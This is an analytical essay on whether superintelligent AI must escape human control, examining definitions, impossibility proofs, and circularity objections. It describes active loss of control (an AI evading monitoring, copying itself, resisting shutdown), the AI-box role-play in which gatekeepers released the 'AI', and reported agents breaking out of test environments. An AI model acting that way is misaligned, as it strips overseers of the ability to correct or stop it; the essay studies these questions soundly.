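# Whether superintelligence must mean loss of human control, and whether the argument that it must is circular

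## What superintelligence, control and loss of control mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether people could keep control of such a system. One side holds that they could not, because a more capable mind would find a way round any restriction a less capable one devised. The other side replies that an AI can override people only if it already has the access and resources to do so, and that assuming it has them means assuming it has already escaped control. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things.

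### Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

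Writers who quote the passage tend to leave out the condition, and a Gizmodo article complains that they almost always do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is best known for warning about superintelligence, yet the quotation in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* stops at the last invention, before the condition. Good thought the point important enough to remark that it was seldom made outside science fiction. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces his remark.

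With the condition in place, the passage treats control as separate from intelligence and leaves open whether people would have it. Good (1962) had already imagined a superhuman machine under control, writing that there should eventually be only one such "oracle" and that the United Nations should control it. In 1951, Alan Turing also allowed for the possibility of control, considering that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good's condition is odd, though, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so their control would depend, at least at first, on its cooperation.

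In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every domain of interest, and many later writers use his definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind give a more exact one in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They reserve the word for a general system that is superhuman at virtually every task people care about, which rules out AlphaGo, a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go. They add that the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that it should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

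Good's machine outthinks any single person, while DeepMind's outthinks a whole research field or a large corporation. The difference matters for control because organisations with staff, computers and money do most of the controlling. A machine could meet Good's definition and still be less capable than those organisations.

None of the three definitions includes control. They all compare performance, so a system on a locked server could meet them as well as one with free access to the internet. But they cover skills that matter for control, because "virtually all" domains must include breaking into computers, persuading people and planning against an opponent. A superintelligence would therefore be very good at getting round restrictions if it had the aim and the means. Some writers go further and define intelligence itself as skill at predicting and steering the world, which brings it much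 closer to power. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit what any system can do.

Existing AI falls short of all three definitions, though it is improving fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. That length doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were still rising fast. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations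 AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Control

Control is people's ability to direct, correct, restrict and stop a system, whether or not it would cooperate. Suppose a company pays its invoices using an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The company directs the agent by deciding which invoices to pay and by what rules. It corrects the agent by using new instructions or retraining to make a lasting change in its behaviour after a mistake. It restricts the agent by capping payments or blocking its access to the payroll system. It stops the agent by shutting it down, along with any copies running elsewhere.

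A company can have some of these abilities and lack others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can still retrain its own copy but cannot stop other people's copies. Because a program is digital, its operators can halt it and resume it later without loss, as Genewein and colleagues point out. But they can also copy it perfectly, memory included, and if the program obtains the means to copy itself, nobody can easily be sure that every copy has stopped.

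Containment means keeping a system inside a boundary. It is a form of restriction, so it is only part of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems, and their developers then moved quickly to tighten restrictions. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. An operator who cannot see that an agent has crossed the boundary will not know to stop it.

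Alignment, unlike control, is the degree to which a system aims at what its developers or users want. A badly aligned system can be under full control, for example if it runs on an isolated machine and its operators check every output before use. People can also lack control over a well-aligned system, if it does what they want but nobody could stop it should that change. Alignment makes control less necessary, and control limits the damage when alignment fails. Good's word "docile" blurs the distinction between alignment and control, because people can count on a docile machine to cooperate, while control has to work even when they can't.

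Control also differs from legal authority. A board of directors may have the legal right to shut a system down while its engineers cannot find all the copies. Or the engineers could shut it down within a minute, but no director dares give the order because the company's hospitals depend on it. The board has the right to stop the system in both cases, but in the first it no longer has the ability. In the second it does, though the harm a shutdown would cause may stop the board from using it.

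People can also control things they do not understand. Brewers managed fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Nor does understanding guarantee control, since meteorologists understand hurricanes well but cannot steer them. Not knowing how an AI model works inside therefore does not by itself put the model beyond control, but it does make control harder. In particular, engineers are guessing when they try to correct a model if they cannot tell whether retraining has removed a behaviour or only taught the model to show it less often in tests.

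### Loss of control

Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that getting control back is impossible or extremely costly. In practice, people can see that a system does harm and still cannot constrain it. If a thief steals an AI system and runs it, the system is still under someone's control, so the danger is misuse. The definition does not specify how much harm follows. Human extinction is the worst consequence that experts discuss, but a system that people cannot bring back under control might do far less damage.

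The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, uses a looser definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term "loss of control" whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The definition does not require this to last. The panel was writing about agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people halted them. One could argue that this was a temporary loss of control under the looser definition. It would not count under the strict definition because people recovered after a restriction failed, though the failure was serious.

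Some analysts prefer a scale to a single threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades cases by level. Its Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and containment options are limited, is close to the strict sense. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. If so, the looser definition may include early stages of a process whose end is all that the strict definition covers, and anyone who reports "loss of control" should say which stage they mean.

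Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system's own behaviour undermines control, for example by evading monitoring, copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people become unable to exercise control even though the AI doesn't resist. For example, a government might rely on AI for decisions that its officials no longer know how to make, so they keep their formal powers but can't use them. The argument that a superintelligence must escape human control is mainly about active loss, although a society that had become dependent on AI would be less able to resist an active attempt.

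### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world, and it requires access, resources and permission as well as capability. For example, a chess program might beat every human player, but all it can do is receive a position and return a move. It has no money or network connection, and it cannot stop its owner from closing it. A version that played better would be more capable at chess but would have no more power.

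The mathematics behind DeepMind's definition draws the same line. Genewein and colleagues ground their idea of general intelligence, informally, in a measure that two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, μ is an environment with a task in it, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. The actions open to the agent are part of μ, not π. An agent can therefore have an enormous score and still achieve very little in the one environment where it runs, if that environment offers it few actions.

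The chess example is limited evidence because a chess program, like AlphaGo, is narrow and therefore not a superintelligence. A general system that produced only text would still affect the world through its readers, and it would be of little use unless somebody acted on its output. Capability and power are different, but broad capability might still tend to bring power. Whether it does is an empirical question.

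Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its developers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and operates in an environment that leaves it room to do so. A system that is superintelligent as Good, Bostrom and DeepMind define the term is certain to meet only the second condition, capability. Its goal depends on how developers train and design it, including whether they build a tool that keeps to a set task or an agent that acts on its own. Its environment depends largely on people's decisions about which systems it connects to, what it may do there without approval, and how much depends on those systems. An AI that can already break into computers may be able to change some of those decisions, and much of the dispute is about how much it could change.

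### Four strengths of the claim

"Superintelligence means loss of control" can express at least four claims, and evidence that supports one may do nothing for another.

- Loss of control follows by logic. Given what the words mean, perhaps with the help of mathematics, a superintelligence under human control is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. A single coherent description of a controlled superintelligence would refute this.
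- Loss of control follows given how the world works. A controlled superintelligence is conceivable, but physics, computing and human behaviour ensure that every real attempt to build one ends in loss of control. One workable method of keeping control, which people would in fact use, is enough to defeat the claim.
- Loss of control is the default outcome. It will happen unless people take precautions that they are not now on course to take. This is a forecast about present trends, and a world that changes course and stays in control does not refute it.
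- Loss of control is possible. At least one realistic series of events leads there. The claim gives no probability, and to refute it a critic would have to close off every such route.

The necessity claim, that superintelligence must bring loss of control, covers only the logical claim and the claim about how the world works. The definitions of superintelligence from Good, Bostrom and DeepMind don't support the logical claim, because none of them includes anything about control. Defenders of the logical claim must either prove it mathematically or define superintelligence as something that escapes control, and the second option exposes them to the charge of circularity.

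Most people in the dispute defend the default claim or the possibility claim, even when their slogans sound stronger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His remark supports the view that present trends lead to danger, but it also implies that a plan might exist. The UN panel is more cautious and does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not accept the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Other experts think such outcomes are implausible because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree with Hubinger and the panel about likelihood, so refuting the necessity claim would not settle the disagreement.

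## Whether control can be proved impossible

Some writers have tried to prove that people could not control a superintelligence, either from the definition of superintelligence or from theorems about what computers can calculate. If such a proof worked, nobody would need to experiment on weaker systems to settle the question.

### The argument from the definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that no possible world contains a superintelligence under human control. Earlier writers had made similar claims without spelling out why, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control". Rudnick's proof has ten steps, which reduce to these:

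1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. To solve the control problem is to gain a way of limiting what a superintelligence can do.
3. If humans solve it, at least one human can limit a superintelligence.
4. Whoever can limit a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is.
5. At least one human is then as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.
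6. Humans therefore cannot solve the control problem.

Good's and Bostrom's definitions support the opening premise, but the argument depends mainly on the premise that whoever limits a superintelligence must match its intelligence. This is false as a general rule about minds, as Rudnick admits. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, controls ants, which are more intelligent than it is. It makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of the ant's body and infects others. Researchers found the fungus in the muscles of infected ants but not in their brains, so it seems to control the ant's body directly without changing what the ant wants.

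Rudnick responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences. An ant is not one, so the fungus is no longer a counterexample. But the restriction also removes the main reason to believe the premise, which was that it followed from a general rule that the less intelligent never limit the more intelligent. Without that rule, the premise is an unsupported assertion that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one. This is slightly broader than the conclusion, since it also covers dogs and weaker AI systems, but for humans the two claims are the same. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reason, which is what makes an argument circular.

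Rudnick therefore needs a separate reason to think that superintelligences are special, and concedes that the true reason is unknown. Rudnick suggests that consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power, and that perhaps when a mind reaches some higher level of intelligence, lesser minds can no longer limit it. Rudnick also cites a role-play that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked by text to a gatekeeper, who stood to gain $10 by keeping it in. He played twice, and both gatekeepers let him out. This doesn't prove that control is impossible, which would require showing that every gatekeeper must give way.

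Rudnick also relies on a comparison with chess. Nobody can win a fair game against the program AlphaZero, although a person might win by cheating, such as by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. Rudnick argues that outside chess the only rules are the laws of physics, so intelligence alone decides a contest over control. This doesn't follow, because the laws of physics don't require both sides to start with equal time, equipment or information. People can therefore use advantages that would count as cheating in chess. Developers can prepare for years before they switch a system on, and they can use other computers to watch it. These advantages may not be enough, but nobody can show that by logic alone.

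The step from "humans" to "at least one human" also has a gap, because a thousand engineers might together limit a machine that none of them could limit alone. DeepMind's stricter definition closes this gap but does not support the disputed premise.

Rudnick considers two ways in which humans might still limit a superintelligence. First, developers could give a weaker AI a goal, such as human happiness, that it keeps while it improves itself into a superintelligence. The AI would have a reason to keep the goal, because changing it would look like a loss according to the goal it already has. In an example from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Gandhi would refuse to press a button that made him stop wanting peace. Second, a superintelligence might agree to a limit that people asked for.

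Rudnick replies that neither would be "significant" control, which requires a human-imposed limit that lasts as long as the system does. A brain injury might change Gandhi's moral judgement, a cosmic ray might alter the AI's memory, and the AI could withdraw its consent at any time. Rudnick has a point about cooperation, since a superintelligence that stays within limits only because it wants to may be aligned without being under control.

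But the reply is no longer an argument that significant control is logically impossible. To prove that, Rudnick would have to show that such a limit never lasts, and these examples show only that it might not last. In some possible worlds, no cosmic ray strikes the wrong place and the limit holds until the system's last day. That day could also come soon. Suppose people run a superintelligence for an hour in a sealed room and then destroy the machine. It might well talk its way out, but it is logically possible that it would fail.

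### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues rely on a mathematical theorem rather than a definition. They argue that perfect containment would require a calculation that no computer can perform, similar to the halting problem of determining whether a program will ever finish.

The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program, with any input, and always correctly determines in a finite time whether the program will halt. Some cases are easy. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten halts, and one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever. But often the answer isn't obvious. Consider a program that checks each even number above two and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number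 exists, so finding out whether the program halts requires settling his conjecture.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. If somebody had written a perfect halt-checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it halts at once. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author can always make the catalogue wrong by looking up the entry and doing the reverse.

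Alfonseca and colleagues extend Turing's result from halting to harm. Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R with any input D and always determines correctly whether running R on D will harm people. Now take any computation T with any input I, such as the search for Goldbach's number, and write a program called HaltHarm with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
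2. Harm people.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes. Therefore:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

Anyone with the harm-checker could use it to find out whether T halts on I. Since T could be any program and I any input, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. So there can be no perfect harm-checker.

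To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a perfect harm-checker, and they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

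### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, made a much stronger claim in the title of a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, traces the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. But engineers care about particular programs. The Centre points out that people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, researchers have proved that a particular operating system meets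 its specification.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all programs of its size on Turing's abstract computer. No general method can find the busy beaver for every size. When the journal version of their paper appeared (Alfonseca et al., 2021), mathematicians knew the answer only for sizes below five, and about 40 programs of size five seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the leading candidate, a program that halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver of size five. The general problem is still unsolvable. Alfonseca and colleagues explain in the journal version that people may be able to find the answer for any given size, but the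 methods they need become more complex without limit.

Suppose a checker approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and blocks everything else. If the proofs cover the right property, this checker never lets a harmful program through, though it blocks some harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the strategy must also allow every harmless action. They have shown that no checker can block every harmful program while allowing every harmless one.

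Operators can limit running time too. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A standard neural network stops after a fixed number of operations, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly might never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces it to. Once every run is sure to end, a second program can check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. Testing every possible input in advance is also possible in principle, but there are about 10^30 possible inputs of just 100 bits. The harder problem, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the checking program. Someone has to specify what counts as a bad output, and an output may do harm only because of what people later do with it.

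People can also restrict a program without predicting what it will do. A web browser, for example, runs code from strangers and keeps it away from the user's files without first working out whether the code will halt. These barriers sometimes fail because of errors in a particular browser, but engineers can find and fix those errors.

The proof relies on a barrier of this kind. HaltHarm can safely run any computation T because T is sealed off from the world, and HaltHarm does harm afterwards only because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can carry out a harmful operation. If no program on the machine could harm anyone, a checker that always answered "harmless" would always be right. Such a machine might be of little use, since even its written answers could mislead somebody. But designers decide how much access to give a machine, and the proof relies on their having given it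 enough to do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restrictions strict enough for formal proof would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, because it would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that a system could surpass people at every task they face without running arbitrary programs, because those tasks are not arbitrary. CSER is right as a point of logic, but the restriction would make the system less useful, since AI agents already write and run their own code in ordinary work. CSER also grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when prediction is possible in principle.

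The proof does not depend on superior intelligence. It only requires a machine that can run any program, such as a phone. Turing remarked that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can do the same. Alfonseca told the technology site Synced that people could not fully control an AI of human ability either, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). If the theorem showed that people must lose control of a superintelligence, it would show the same about phones and employees. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people are confident enough to keep using billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war.

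They doubt that this confidence would carry over to superintelligence. The journal version adds a concession missing from the preprint, that approximate checking can make the error rate as small as one likes but never zero. A checker that errs once in a million cases may be good enough for ordinary software, but it may not be for a system that deliberately searches for the case the checker gets wrong. This is a better reason for worry than the theorem, but it depends on what the system wants and what it is able to try, and computability theory cannot settle either.

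### Systems that change themselves

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the impossibility results. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed system on one finite machine, but argues that the check may take impossibly long. Chess is finite, for example, yet no computer could work through its roughly 10^44 positions. He adds that a system able to rewrite its own code will not remain the system that people checked.

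Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem treats self-modification as a computable rule, Φ, that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the successor's behavior depends only on the original's behavior, then whether Φ leaves a program's safety unchanged also depends only on that program's behavior, and the answer differs between programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine the answer for every program. He adds that using a second AI as a supervisor would not solve the problem. A weaker AI would miss some violations, and one general enough to follow everything the first did would need a supervisor of its own.

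The theorem rules out a certificate that covers all future versions in advance, but people can still hold each version back until they have checked it. Because Φ is computable, they can produce the successor's code without running it and reject any version they fail to verify. Gumbau Mezquita discusses arrangements of this kind and their drawbacks. Under "proof-carrying code", an AI has to supply a proof of safety before it acts, so it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. "Shielding" can restrict the AI to a small set of permitted changes, which prevents some self-improvement. Developers could also limit how many steps ahead it plans, or cut it off from outside networks.

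Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow system can have a lasting certificate of safety. But he counts a system as general only if it has unrestricted freedom to rewrite itself, and the definitions of superintelligence from Good, Bostrom and DeepMind don't require that freedom. A system could outperform people at everything even if only its developers could change its weights. He also says that self-modifying systems may in fact be safe, and that no general theorem can settle whether a particular one will ever go wrong.

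In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that perfect alignment and full control are mathematically impossible. They suggest letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. To test the idea, they ran ten ethical debates among language models, with some assigned to provoke the others, and analysed 1,029 comments. Openly available models changed their stated opinions often, while proprietary models rarely did. The experiment measures how easily models shift their views in conversation, so it offers little evidence about whether people could stop a model.

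Other results concern particular ways of making models safe. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines training that makes some outputs less likely but none impossible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes five barriers to alignment, including the difficulty of checking a model and a tendency for training to make matters worse. These findings are reasons not to rely on training and filters alone, but they do not show that people lack other means of control, such as denying a model a network connection.

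### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines theorems with evidence from many fields. He begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, he argues, and nobody has shown that the control problem is. But the claim that it is unsolvable needs proof just as much. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, on how broad that claim is. Calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a statement about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback. Christiano sees little evidence of impossibility in the failures so far, because people usually either solve a cleanly stated problem about algorithms within ten years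 or prove it impossible.

Yampolskiy then distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger orders it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
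- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it believes that a workout would be good for them.

He argues that none of these can provide both safety and control with "100% certainty". He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", any response both obeys and disobeys the order, so the AI cannot carry it out. Under delegated control the AI decides everything, so people have no control by definition. The other two lie in between, and each gives up some safety for control or the reverse.

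The paradox shows that no soldier, dog or superintelligence can carry out a self-contradictory order. A passenger whose car receives the order still has control, because they can pull the brake. Control does not require a system to obey every possible order. People might hand over all their decisions, but the example of delegated control doesn't show that they must.

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem from control theory, in which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must contain a model of whatever it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator. People who only want to keep a system inside a boundary, or to cut its power when it crosses one, can use a much cruder model.

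He also raises a dilemma about malicious users. If an AI resists their orders, he argues, everyone else loses the freedom to use it as they see fit, and if it obeys, they may do terrible damage. This is a difficulty for anyone who sells access to a powerful system, but it does not make control impossible. An operator can give some people authority over a system and deny it to others, and the harm a criminal does with an obedient system is misuse rather than a loss of control.

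Most of these arguments depend on the demand for certainty, which Yampolskiy defends by arguing that people may not survive a single failure. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a later version of his argument premise by premise. In it he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

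The arithmetic behind the comparison is sound. If the chance of an irreversible failure is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the risk over a century is about 63%, and over a long enough period failure becomes almost certain. But this assumes that the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. If people started at 1% and halved the risk every year, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2%. No known law stops p from falling, whereas the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion whatever engineers do. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, to modify themselves and to meet malicious people, all of which could keep p high. He may be right, but this forecast does not prove that control is impossible. Safety also does not require software without bugs, since most bugs do not cause irreversible disasters.

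The best reply to Yampolskiy's thesis draws on his own concession that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". People would then have imperfect control, as they do over aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they would not have lost control. Yampolskiy would answer that partial safety is not enough when the worst outcome is extinction. That is an argument about how much risk to accept, and it can justify not building a superintelligence even if people could probably control one. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes a standard that does not require certainty, under which the risk remaining after all precautions must be limited, justified and open to reassessment. A developer could not meet this standard merely by taking every available precaution, because the remaining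 risk might still be too high.

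## The objection that the argument is circular

The argument that superintelligence must mean loss of human control needs premises about the world, because neither the definition of superintelligence nor the theory of computation proves that conclusion. Critics say those premises often include loss of control itself, which would make the argument circular.

### A test for circularity

The premises of a valid argument together always contain its conclusion. Suppose a detective argues that a suspect did not stab a man in London at nine o'clock because he was on a train near Leeds at the time. Anyone who accepts the time and place of the stabbing and the suspect's whereabouts has already accepted that he didn't do it. But the argument isn't circular, because someone who thinks the suspect is guilty can check the pathologist's report and the ticket inspector's records without first changing their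 mind. If the detective argues that the suspect is innocent because he would never stab anyone, the same person has no reason to agree.

An argument is therefore circular unless someone who doubts its conclusion has independent reason to accept each premise. A circular argument may still have a true conclusion, since the suspect may really be incapable of violence, and a non-circular one may still have a false premise, for example if the inspector wrote down the wrong train.

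Whether the argument is circular depends on the reasons people give as well as on their wording. The claim "A superintelligence would escape control" may be assumed in one article and argued for at length in another. People can assume loss of control in at least four places: the definition of intelligence, a premise that states it outright, an assumption about how much power the AI has, and a rule that no safeguard can work.

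### A definition that includes steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines would kill everyone. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this definition "builds their conclusion into their premise". The reviewer argues that understanding and acting are separate abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but cannot clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and a means of acting on the world. Including steering in the definition of intelligence makes it true by definition that every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world, so nobody needs to look at how particular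 systems behave.

The objection's success depends on whether "steering" refers to capability or to power. A definition based on power assumes much of what is in dispute, while one based on capability leaves open how much power a superintelligence would have.

Even a system that has power by definition could still be under human control, because it might steer where people want and stop when they tell it to. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that steers its games against human players to checkmate, no matter what the players try. They mention in passing that the human could turn it off.

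*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, responds to this kind of criticism. It accepts that other people may define intelligence differently, but claims that no system could become superhuman at prediction without some steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering new physics, and a system that does this has to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change its plan if, for example, the magnets are too weak. Even a system that only thinks has to choose what to think about next.

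The claim that good prediction takes planning passes the test for circularity, because a person who expects people to stay in control can still examine it. But it isn't enough to show that superintelligence must mean loss of human control. Reason's reviewer points out that a system unable to run experiments will predict less accurately, and that a weather model able to run them would still not control the weather. A system that orders stronger magnets is steering something, but that doesn't mean it is steering the people who supervise it.

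Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument on the same page, about the outcomes a system steers toward. Reality determines which predictions are right, so two good predictors with the same information will come to agree. Developers can score a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which rewards it for reporting its true estimates. Goals have no equivalent score. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still want opposite things.

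Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anyone who prefers some outcomes to others and doesn't waste opportunities acts as if they had beliefs about what is likely and a "utility function" that measures how much they value each outcome. Developers can check the beliefs for accuracy, but the theorem allows any utility function. More training can therefore improve a system's predictions without bringing its goals closer to what people want.

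That is a reason to expect misalignment, and it assumes nothing about control. The argument still has to show that a misaligned system would act against people and succeed. According to another page on the site, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, chapters 3 to 5 of the book argue that an AI would have the motive, and chapter 6 argues that it would have the means. These chapters may not persuade a doubter, but they give reasons that don't depend on the definition, so the reviewer goes too far in calling the alignment problem a tautology under it.

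The reviewer also observes that markets meet the book's definition, because they predict scarcity and steer resources. Markets have brought prosperity, the reviewer adds, although nobody fully controls them. This is some evidence against the inference that a system that steers outcomes will cause disaster. It is weaker evidence that people would keep control, because the example relies on nobody fully controlling markets, although governments can regulate them and exchanges can suspend trading.

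A description of superintelligence can assume loss of control more directly than Yudkowsky and Soares's definition does. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport summarises Yudkowsky's worry as being about AI so much smarter than humans that "we cannot hope to contain or control them". Newport is a critic describing a fear, so he may not mean this as a definition. Anyone who did define superintelligence this way would still have to show that a machine far smarter than people would meet the definition, which is the original question of whether people could control it.

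### Loss of control as a stated premise

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument that AI threatens human existence to two premises and a conclusion:

- People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
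- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

This argument is not circular as it stands, because loss of control is a premise and the conclusion is about existential risk. A person could accept that people would lose control of a superintelligence and still expect it to leave them alone. But the argument cannot show that people would lose control, because it assumes they would. Müller and Cannon support that premise only with the remark that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control, which does not establish that controlling them is impossible.

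The argument would also work with a weaker premise. A risk requires only a chance of harm, so the conclusion would still follow if a superintelligence merely could be out of control. Only someone defending the claim that superintelligence must mean loss of control needs the stronger wording.

Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, though they think the premise about control is true if properly understood. General intelligence is the human kind, only more of it, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a goal that somebody else has set. They compare the first to a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war, and the second to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders. They argue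 that only general intelligence would put a system beyond control and only instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, so no single kind of intelligence makes both premises true.

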